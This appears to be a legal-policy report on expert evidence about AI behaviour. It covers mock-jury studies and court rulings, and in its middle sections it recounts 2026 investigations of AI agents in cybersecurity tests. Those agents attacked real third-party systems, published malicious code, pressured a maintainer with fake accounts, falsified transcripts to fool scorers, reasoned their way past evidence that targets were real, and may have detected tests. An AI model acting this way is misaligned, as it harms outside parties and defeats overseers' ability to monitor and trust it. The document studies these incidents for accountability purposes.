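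Nguyen and colleagues conclude that when a deployer and a user were both careless, the law should let the victim collect full compensation from either. They acknowledge that this would not help when blame shifts only to the victim.

### Doctors who follow or override an AI

Older experiments concern professionals who use AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) described a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. The analysis covered 1,356 US adults, who rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

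Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults in 2023. The table arranges both sets of ratings by the dose the patient received:

| Dose given | Did the AI recommend it? | Rating, 2020 | Rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 |
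| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard | No | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In a 2020 experiment, participants rated doctors 1.22 points higher for following the AI's advice, whichever dose they gave, and 0.68 points higher for giving the standard dose. They rated a doctor who gave a nonstandard dose on the AI's advice above one who gave the standard dose against it. This was surprising because legal scholars had warned that the law would punish doctors who followed an AI's advice to depart from standard care.

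Tacconelli and colleagues describe their result as a replication, and the pattern is the same. But the AI's support made a difference of only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before, and the two middle rows no longer differed reliably. Attitudes to AI may have changed in those three years, but differences between the two samples could also explain some of the drop.

They also gave the case to 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians were more lenient overall than the American lay people, and they rated following the AI's nonstandard advice about as highly as following its standard advice.

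Radiologists who override an AI seem to face a similar penalty. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 people judged two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. In the brain-bleed case, just over 56 percent sided with the patient when the description mentioned no AI. That share was 50 percent when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

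Some participants also learned the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of scans the AI calls clear that contain an abnormality. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information reduced the share of participants who sided with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI "gets everything perfect", and that learning otherwise makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. This cannot fully explain the result, because the radiologist here had agreed with the AI. Perhaps the error rate made a missed bleed seem like a mistake that careful radiologists sometimes make.

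The radiologist's procedure also affected how participants judged the case. In a follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the AI correctly flagged the bleed and the radiologist overrode it. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already visible, 106 of 142 participants (74.7 percent) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) did. The radiologist made the same error in both versions, so the 22-point difference came from the procedure. The case was the same as in the earlier experiment, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, and the single-read result is close to the earlier figure of nearly three-quarters.

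In all these medical cases, a trained person saw the AI's output and decided what to do with it, but the pharmacy's chatbot replied directly to the customer. The findings would apply more closely if a pharmacist had approved the reply first. They suggest that some jurors would be lenient towards a pharmacist who had trusted the chatbot.

### Changing what the expert says

No published experiment appears to have varied expert testimony about a language model. Bernstein's comes closest because it used error rates, the kind of number an expert would give when testifying about a model's behaviour, but participants read them in a case description and no witness had to defend them. Tobia and colleagues left the effect of opposing experts to future work. Researchers could give one group of mock jurors an account of the model's circuits and another the results of a thousand reruns, or have the expert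 sound certain to one group and admit doubts to another.

The closest evidence comes from other kinds of expert testimony. *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,853 people on a murder case involving touch DNA, the traces people leave on things they handle. The third used two versions of the expert's testimony, each about 850 words long, with the same conclusion and basis. One version was clear and confident, while in the other the expert was less sure and less fluent, and kept saying "like".

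Participants found the clear version more satisfying (6.06 against 5.67 out of 7) and thought its expert knew more, but they were not reliably more likely to convict. Gittings and colleagues do report an indirect effect, in which the clear version raised the expert's perceived expertise and people who perceived more expertise convicted more often. The second link is only a correlation, and participants gave their verdicts before they rated the expert, so voting guilty may have led them to think better of a witness whose evidence supported that verdict.

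The experiment also varied confidence and clarity together, so its results can't be used to predict how jurors would react to an expert who speaks clearly but admits she is unsure of part of her opinion. Nobody has tested that combination, and doing so may be the most useful remaining experiment for such witnesses.

The expert's background had less influence on verdicts than lawyers might expect. In all three experiments, participants thought an expert with a doctorate knew more than one with a bachelor's degree, but the doctorate did not affect verdicts. In the second, they thought a technician who had collected and processed the DNA knew more about the case than a supervisor who had only read the report. Jurors might likewise think an expert who reran the chatbot herself knew more about the case than one who reviewed someone else's results, but handling the evidence affected verdicts only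 in the first experiment.

Jurors may also recognise strong evidence without giving it more weight. *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* compares three kinds of testimony in a case where a child had withdrawn an accusation. Participants rated research-based testimony as the strongest, but their verdicts did not differ to the same degree. They also found testimony about a named syndrome more credible than the control testimony, although both rested on clinical intuition. The name may have added to its credibility, and if so, a witness who talks about "circuits" could benefit in the same way.

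Cross-examination can help jurors tell good science from bad. In *Individual versus group decision making*, mock jurors did this better when a lawyer's questions exposed the flaws in the weaker study, partly because deliberation was more productive after such questions. Some earlier experiments had found cross-examination ineffective, possibly because their participants never discussed the case.

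### What online mock juries leave out

The same doubt applies to the experiments on AI, in which participants decided alone. The radiology follow-up shows how much this could matter. Suppose a court draws twelve people at random from a population in which a proportion p favours the patient. The chance that the patient has a majority before any discussion is:

P(majority) = Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

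If p is 74.7 percent, as after the single read, the patient starts with a majority on 94 percent of juries. If p is 52.9 percent, as after the double read, the patient starts with a majority on 47 percent, and another 22 percent start evenly split. The gap between the single and double read is therefore 22 points for individual jurors but 47 points for juries. Discussion might then widen the gap between juries or remove it, for instance if a juror points out that the radiologist ignored a correct warning in both versions.

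The participants also read a short description, often about a paragraph long, that stated the important facts as settled. Tacconelli and colleagues, for example, told participants that the doctor's decision had caused the harm. The participants didn't see a witness hesitate, contradict an earlier statement or struggle with a question. A real juror might hear several days of conflicting evidence about whether the chatbot's instructions caused the advice, and would have to remember it.

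The samples also don't look much like a jury. Nguyen and colleagues recruited only people with at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 who opened the survey didn't finish it. Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 of 2,060 people for failing comprehension checks, though including them did not change the results. Such exclusions reduce noise in an experiment, but a court can't dismiss every juror who misunderstands the expert. Tacconelli and colleagues defend such simulations on the ground that there are still too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study.

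More realistic tests are beginning. Andrew Chen's *AI in COURT* describes mock trials at New Zealand's High Courts with real judges, senior lawyers and expert witnesses, though these address whether a court should admit AI evidence, not how a jury would weigh it. In the UK, PROBabLE Futures, a project supported by Responsible AI UK, plans two mock criminal trials for late 2026 and 2027 to test whether explanations of AI evidence that seem convincing in research remain convincing under cross-examination. While preparing the trials, the team consulted specialists in policing, law, psychology and the AI industry, who warned that a jury absorbed in how an AI tool works could overlook a weak police investigation. Jurors in the pharmacy case could make a similar mistake if the experts argued at length about circuits and nobody asked who had tested the chatbot.

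## Investigations of real incidents by experts with inside access

Mock jurors read a short description of the facts, but in a real case someone has to work out what the AI system did and why. In the summer of 2026, language models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and the investigators published long accounts of their methods. These accounts are the closest thing yet to an expert report on why a model acted as it did, although no court commissioned them. The investigators could read the models' full chains of thought, and some could also rerun the models or consult the training records, which is access that few expert witnesses will have.

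### Anthropic's first explanation and its retraction

Anthropic investigated four incidents that occurred during exercises in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of data. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but an error in the test environment had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed. An unreleased research model broke into a stranger's system and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's computer after trying and failing to abandon the task.

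Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents over about six weeks. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, treated the three incidents known at the time mostly as operational failures, in which Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also blamed the models' own behaviour. In September, it wrote that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said".

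Anthropic's revised account describes two faults. One is biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify continuing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic deserves credit for retracting the July explanation, which was more favorable to its product. But an expert who had relied on the developer's analysis and testified to that explanation in August would soon have had to correct that testimony.

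### Reading the chain of thought

Anthropic's main method was to read what the model wrote between actions. The stated weakness of this method is that models do not always write down what influences them, as the laboratory tests with planted hints also showed.

In its chain of thought, Mythos 5 described 72 percent of the results it received as part of a simulation and did not address whether another 27 percent were real. It clearly labelled only three results, about 1 percent, as real. In one of these cases, it went on to write that uploading the package to the real site would be an attack on the outside world and unacceptable, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. When security companies' scanners later installed the package, the model described the scanners as scripted actors in the exercise.

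To check whether this reading of the evidence was reasonable, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results came from a real system. For the research model, the figures were 66 percent for the fresh copies and 31 percent in the original transcript. Anthropic takes these gaps as evidence of bias.

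The comparison is imperfect because the fresh copies were asked a direct question, whereas the original model was working on a task and raised the matter only incidentally. The copies also hadn't seen the instruction that there was no internet access. That instruction was false, but the original model had some reason to give it weight, so part of the gap may reflect reasonable reliance on what the operators had told it.

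A chain of thought can also mislead its reader. Anthropic tested an automated monitor, another language model that reads transcripts after the event, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions when it was given the chain of thought and about 50 percent when it was given only the actions and their results. Human readers might be misled just as easily, so an expert in the pharmacy case should review what the chatbot did before reading its stated reasons.

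### Questioning the model partway through

Investigators can approximate going back and asking a model what it was thinking. They cut the transcript at a chosen point, insert a question as if a person had interrupted, and sample many answers. Anthropic did this throughout the Mythos 5 transcript, asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, about 88 percent of answers acknowledged that its actions might. By the time it published the package, almost none did. The figure rose back to about 40 percent after the system condensed the earlier part of the transcript into a summary, although nothing in the outside world had changed.

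The main weakness Anthropic reports is that the wording of the question affects the answer. "What's going on?" often gets a different reply from "Are you connected to the real internet?" The answer also depends on who the model is told will read it. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of answers to the ordinary question, and in 27 percent when the researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. When the model admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7 percent.

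Trial lawyers would object to some of the questions as leading. In 75 percent of samples, Opus 4.7 answered that it had permission to access the real company's system. The researchers then asked who had granted that permission, whether it covered a real company's live system, and what the model should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant. Every time, the model conceded that it had no permission. Anthropic interprets this as an acknowledgement that the model had overstepped, but the follow-up strongly suggested that answer. The research model likewise conceded bias in every reply, after a question that had already described how it was being biased. A fair control would put the same challenge to a model that did have permission, or one whose reasoning had been balanced, to see whether it also admitted fault.

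### Rerunning the incident with edited evidence

Resampling from an edited transcript avoids this problem because it measures what the model does and doesn't rely on its account of itself. With Opus 4.7, Anthropic wanted to know whether the attack depended on the model's view of what was real or on its view of what it was allowed to do:

| Added to the transcript | Replays in which the model acted on the real company's system | Replays in which it went beyond reading data |
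|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made almost none. This helps explain why the attack happened.

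Mythos 5 reacted differently. Anthropic replayed its transcript from the moment before it committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. But it acted outside the exercise about 45 percent of the time with or without them. It stopped publishing the package by the original route only when a line stated unambiguously that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of replays.

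The timing of a warning also mattered. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 percent of replays when a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing it read, but in only 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model continues a course of action largely because it has already begun.

Resampling also changed how the research model's decision to stop should be understood. In the original transcript, it recognised a real company and ended the attack, which looks like good judgement. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. Whether it would have stopped eventually depends on how its decisions are related. If each stretch of ten actions gave it a fresh and independent chance to stop, then:

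P(stopped after n stretches) = 1 − (1 − 0.055)ⁿ

This gives 43 percent after ten stretches and 94 percent after fifty. But if the model tends to stick to a view it has already formed, it could have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

In another version, the researchers wrote the opening words of the research model's reasoning. The model stopped every time those words included a statement that the company was real, and never stopped when they included a statement that the internet was simulated. After a neutral statement, it stopped in 14 percent of replays, compared with 5.5 percent with no inserted text. Inserting any text may therefore affect the result, so an expert who reports the change from 5.5 to 100 percent should also disclose the result for the neutral statement.

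Anthropic acknowledges that its edits and simulated responses cannot reproduce the original conditions perfectly. Each replay also starts partway through, so it carries over any earlier harmful actions. Other language models graded the results, and the researchers could not check every grade. They have more confidence in differences between versions than in any single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both versions similarly. In the pharmacy case, an expert would therefore be on firmer ground testifying that deleting a sentence from the instructions halved the rate of dangerous advice than that the rate was exactly 3 in 1,000.

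Anthropic still writes that it trusts chains of thought and answers to questions more than resampling or internal evidence, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This is surprising because in July it relied on the model's words for a claim it had to withdraw. A judge would also ask about a method's error rate, which researchers' familiarity with the method doesn't measure. The ranking makes more sense when the question is what the model believed, since resampling can address that only indirectly.

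### The UK replays and the problem of a model that notices

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately allowed Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August, researchers at the institute were not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

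Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated the incident by replaying it. On long tasks, the model periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating, for example, that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the responses, or asked it a direct question.

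After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. With so few replays, the true rate of continuing could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

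Anthropic, by contrast, found that a single unambiguous line was enough to stop the original plan. The outcomes may differ because Anthropic put its line in the latest result, while the institute put its warnings in a long summary. That explanation would fit the finding that reminders lose their effect within a few turns, but neither study tested it, and the two replayed different incidents.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 clearly invalid reasons that models gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 sometimes cited the computer's clock showing 2026, which was the correct year. It gave more of these reasons than any other model tested, including less capable ones, and every invalid reason supported a conclusion that would let it continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions helped them finish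 their tasks. The one-sided pattern supports their description, but their evidence about training is much weaker, as they acknowledge, because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

Their results also depend on how questions to the models are worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that this would harm a real person. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between answer and action. The replays also start differently from the real incident. In the original summary, the model had called real people "personas" and parts of the environment a "sim". Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these words with neutral ones in every experiment, so their results cannot show how much the model's own misleading notes contributed to the attack.

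To see whether the incident was a one-off, the researchers also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent, Opus 5 in 1 percent and Opus 5.5 in none. When Mythos 5 did not get that far, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its chain of thought, such as being unable to open an email account. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5 might therefore attack more often if attacking were easier.

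A model may detect that a replay is a test. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that someone might be testing them, and the researchers could not tell whether the models had improved or become better at detecting tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 percent of the invented scenarios. The researchers left Astra out of the main replay results because it flagged a possible simulation so often. In the invented scenarios, it described the results it received as fabricated in 89 percent of runs.

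A defendant could benefit if a system behaves well only because it has detected that an expert is testing it. The pharmacy's chatbot would be easier to test than a hacking agent, because a short message about a missed dose looks the same whether a customer or an expert sends it.

### Evidence from internal activity

Anthropic also looked inside its models with two tools. A natural language autoencoder turns a model's activations into a paragraph of English. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. Anthropic warns that the autoencoder can confabulate, fluently describing something that is not there, and that scores for single words are hard to interpret.

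In 234 actions, Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated. For 44 of these (19 percent), the autoencoder produced a description indicating that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text raised that possibility. The template lens found slightly more activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" when the model called the environment simulated (11.6 percent of positions, against 8.2 percent in comparable text). Anthropic says these results are inconclusive on their own but weakly suggest that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

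The autoencoder also described the model as rationalising in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model had called its actions harmless. Anthropic points out that a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" may only describe the text, because the model was writing an argument for carrying on.

A check on the research model was inconclusive. The autoencoder reliably described rationalising in 10 of the 210 answers in which that model continued its task, and in none of the answers in which it accepted that the target was real and stopped. But the answers in which it stopped contain no argument for continuing, so the same difference would appear if the innocent explanation were true. A better control would be an answer in which the model rightly argues for continuing.

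Anthropic built these models and had complete access to their internals, yet it used no stronger word than "weakly" when describing its evidence of what they privately knew. An outside expert who claimed to have stronger evidence should expect close questioning about how they found it.

### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Mild forms appeared in roughly 2 to 3 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes. The behaviour did not become more common during training, which suggests that training was not rewarding it.

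The search found a decision that probably contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included tasks that had been made impossible, and rewarded only accepting failure on them. The second version's training left out those tasks and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on the company's safety tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company is now "reasonably confident" that leaving out those tasks was a mistake.

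In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it on a wider range of such tasks. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. The experiment shows that such tasks can reduce the problem, but it doesn't measure the effect of the original decision, because the copy trained on more of them than the version Anthropic had rejected. A court could still make more use of this evidence than of the autoencoder's descriptions, because it concerns a choice people made between two products they had already tested.

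### When the record itself is in doubt

All these methods start from a transcript, but in the most complicated incident of the summer, the agents had tampered with some of their transcripts. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test began communicating through an unauthorised message board, and many joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a colleague from the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. It concludes that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack.

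In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, agents falsified the record of what a command did. The cases METR found were small trials. In one, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" appears to have returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents wrote that they wanted to fool the program that scored the test, and they showed little interest in disguising their chains of thought. But METR knows that its search missed some alterations, and it could not rule out more elaborate ones that were harder to detect. The files also lacked a small part of the agents' activity, and the investigators had to reconstruct many of the timestamps.

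Investigators can miss an incident even when the logs recorded it accurately. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident, which was discovered only when staff were assembling material for an outside review. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Records kept by someone else can help confirm what a log shows. Hugging Face gave July 13 as the day it cut off the agents' access, and METR's analysis of the transcripts matches that date. A security team discovered the British incident when it noticed unusual data transfers, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. In the pharmacy case, screenshots on the customer's phone could help confirm the log.

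METR's three investigators could not read all the material themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". Small changes in the instructions could alter the results considerably. One automated search found that at least 20 percent of the agents under investigation had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria put the figure at around 50 percent. The investigators also mistook "PHASEONE", a term that appeared all over the message board, for a stage in a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

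METR cautiously concluded that the agents "seemed" to have attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. The plans and requests on the message board support this conclusion. They are better evidence than an explanation written afterwards because other agents acted on them at the time. METR could not explain some basic facts, such as why a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment on July 12.

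### Investigators who depend on the company

METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice to address gaps they had pointed out. They revised their report substantially each time. METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

OpenAI decided which dates the investigation would cover. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including one, added at OpenAI's request, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and whether similar incidents had occurred. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It also allowed that report to include only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private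 report to the company contained more than a hundred.

One objection to these terms is that a company that helps choose the questions and can edit the answers may influence the result without anyone writing a false sentence. The objection extends to Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Abdullahi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that closer access of this kind raises questions about independent oversight and transparency.

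METR concedes part of the point. It writes that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. But it stands by its conclusions on the seven questions, and says OpenAI removed nothing important to them except where the report notes it. METR also says OpenAI was forthcoming and shared more data on request. This is a reasonable defence of what the report contains, and the extra visits support it, but it does not address the questions that were out of scope.

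The other inquiries were no more independent. Anthropic examined its own product. The UK institute examined a test it had designed, with internet access on and some safeguards off. It also worked closely with Anthropic, under terms that let only a few researchers at each organisation see the unredacted transcripts. Anthropic has since agreed to a broader investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, in which employees may share confidential information. It has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, which may do more for credibility than any promise of independence because critics can now check Anthropic's reading of the chain of thought themselves.

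### What a party's expert could get

An expert in a US federal lawsuit gets access through the party that hired them. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets that party ask to inspect, copy, test or sample relevant material that the other side controls. Rule 26 requires the request to be proportionate to the case and lets the judge restrict access to trade secrets. A customer injured by one reply from a pharmacy's chatbot would struggle to justify weeks inside the developer's offices, let alone a search of its training records. If the customer has sued only the pharmacy, their lawyer would need to subpoena the developer, which could object to the burden.

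In other ways, the expert is in a stronger position than METR was. A judge can order a company to hand over material it would rather withhold, and lawyers can question its employees under oath. The company being sued has no right to choose the expert's questions or edit the report. An expert hired to testify must usually disclose the data they considered and what they were paid, and then face cross-examination. The pressure on the expert comes from their own side, which wants to win the case and decides whether to call them.

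The methods that gave the clearest results in these inquiries are also the most realistic for such an expert. Even without the weights or the training data, the expert can rerun the pharmacy's chatbot with one sentence of its instructions changed. This requires the same version of the model, the same settings and an accurate copy of everything the model received, including any records it looked up. Companies regularly replace their models, so the customer's lawyer should ask for all of this to be preserved as soon as a claim looks likely. Once the developer has retired the model, the expert may have only the log to work from.

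## What courts have let experts say about AI systems

A judge decides which of an expert's findings about an AI system a jury may hear. Few courts have yet ruled on expert evidence about language models, so lawyers have to reason partly from cases about other software.

An early case is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The company that sold it kept the weighting of its factors secret. An expert called by the defendant, Eric Loomis, warned that the sentencing court did not know how the program compared him with other people. The Supreme Court still let judges consider the score, as long as it did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings, including one about the secret weighting. The case concerned sentencing, where most rules of evidence do not apply, so nobody had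 to satisfy a test like Rule 702, although lawyers sometimes cite *Loomis* as approval of black-box evidence. COMPAS was also opaque mainly because its owner kept it secret, which disclosure could have fixed.

### The Autopilot case

*Benavides v. Tesla* is a better guide because the experts could not fully explain the software and their opinions had to pass Rule 702. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee pressed the accelerator until the car reached 62 miles per hour, dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe,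 but it gave no audible warning of them and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the crash without indicating why.

Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled on the experts in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The plaintiffs hired Alan Moore, an engineer who reconstructs accidents, and Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems and AI. Ryan Harrington ran crash tests for Tesla.

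| Opinion | Expert | Main support | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot monitored drivers poorly | Moore | The car's logs of McGee's inattention | Admitted |
| Autopilot monitored drivers poorly | Cummings | Federal investigations and industry practice | Admitted |
| Drivers could use Autopilot on unsuitable roads | Moore and Cummings | Tesla's manual and rival systems | Admitted |
| The car detected obstacles but did not warn or brake | Moore and Cummings | Data and video from the car | Admitted |
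| Tesla trained drivers too little | Cummings | Testimony from McGee and Tesla's own experts | Admitted |
| Tesla trained drivers too little | Moore | No account of what was missing | Excluded |
| Unfinished "beta" software added risk | Moore | No account of why | Excluded |
| No car sold in 2019 would have avoided the crash | Harrington | Night tests at about 60 miles per hour | Admitted |
| No car sold in 2019 would have avoided the crash | Harrington | Daylight tests at 25 miles per hour | Excluded |

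Tesla objected that Cummings did not know enough about how Autopilot interacted with the car's collision warning and emergency braking. Bloom answered that "such an explanation is unnecessary". Under Florida law, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Cummings could do that with the video and Tesla's public claims about Autopilot.

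Whether an expert on an opaque system can rely on that answer depends on the kind of claim. The plaintiffs were suing over a defective product, and the test was what consumers expect, which concerns what the car did rather than how it did it. Some states instead ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. An expert there has to say what the company should have built, and may need to know more about how the system works. In a negligence claim, the question is whether the company took enough care.

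The plaintiffs also argued that the complex algorithms running the three systems made the relationship between them "opaque", which was why Cummings would not say whether Autopilot or the emergency braking had failed. Bloom recorded that argument but did not adopt it as a finding. She held only that the plaintiffs had enough evidence of a design defect, and of its role in the crash, for a jury to decide. Moore listed likely reasons why the car had not braked, including the Tahoe's angle, the lighting and the car's speed. This was the closest the plaintiffs' experts came to testifying about the mechanism, and Bloom considered it immaterial to whether his opinion on the design was admissible.

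The judge required experts to support their conclusions. She excluded Moore's opinion on driver training but allowed Cummings's, although both reached the same conclusion. Moore did not say what drivers should have learned, how that would have reduced the danger, or what standard Tesla had failed to meet. Cummings relied on McGee's testimony that he had received no training, and on admissions by Tesla's experts that drivers learned mostly by trial and error. The judge also excluded Moore's opinion on beta software because he had not explained what Tesla meant by "beta" or why such software was more dangerous, and had said that the opinion "speaks for itself".

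Bloom was more lenient about Moore's opinion that a one-week lockout would have prevented the crash. Autopilot locked drivers out after repeated warnings, but only until they parked and restarted the trip. McGee was locked out 23 times in three months and, on average, was using Autopilot again within two and a half minutes. Tesla argued that longer lockouts would have changed the timing of all the later ones, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off on the day of the crash. Bloom found this persuasive but left the question to the jury, because an expert's opinion must be reliable but doesn't have to be certain.

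Moore also relied on what he called an "empirical study", which consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Bloom agreed with Tesla that the term was inaccurate, but admitted the opinion based on Moore's experience and the logs. A stricter judge could have excluded the opinion under the 2023 amendment to Rule 702.

In August 2025 the jury put Tesla's share of the responsibility at 33 percent (Carscoops). Tesla had to pay $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Electrek, 2026). It had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement offer (Fortune, 2025). Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the case as pending. In July 2026, the Chamber and other business groups urged the appeals court to throw out the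 verdict. They object to a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry, and to the size of the punitive damages. The appeal could therefore change the result without changing the rulings on experts. Those rulings do not bind other courts, and it is not clear from the verdict which expert, if any, persuaded the jurors.

### When a test has to resemble the accident

Harrington's tests are the part of *Benavides* most relevant to anyone who plans to rerun a chatbot. He drove cars from other makers towards a target to show that their warning and braking systems would not have prevented the crash either. Tesla described most of the tests as demonstrations of what the technology could do, but Bloom treated them all as re-creations of the crash, so they had to be "substantially similar" to it.

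Bloom excluded the daylight tests, in which a car approached the back of a dummy vehicle in its own lane at 25 miles per hour, because they were not useful for assessing a high-speed approach to the side of a parked car at night. The night tests were much closer to those conditions. One series lacked the stop sign and flashing light, and its drivers swerved away before impact, but she left those differences for cross-examination.

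A harder problem was that Harrington had switched off the test cars' driver-assistance features. Tesla argued that this matched the accident, because McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that the relevant features were still working. Because the parties disagreed about how to re-create the accident faithfully, Bloom admitted the night tests and said she would probably tell the jury that the features had been off during the tests.

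An expert in the pharmacy case should expect the same questions. Testing a newer version of the chatbot, or the model without the pharmacy's standing instructions, is like testing in daylight at 25 miles per hour. If the parties dispute a setting, such as the temperature, the expert can run the test both ways and let the jury decide which applies. The requirement does not cover demonstrations of a scientific principle, so the expert could use almost any language model to show jurors that the same question can get different answers.

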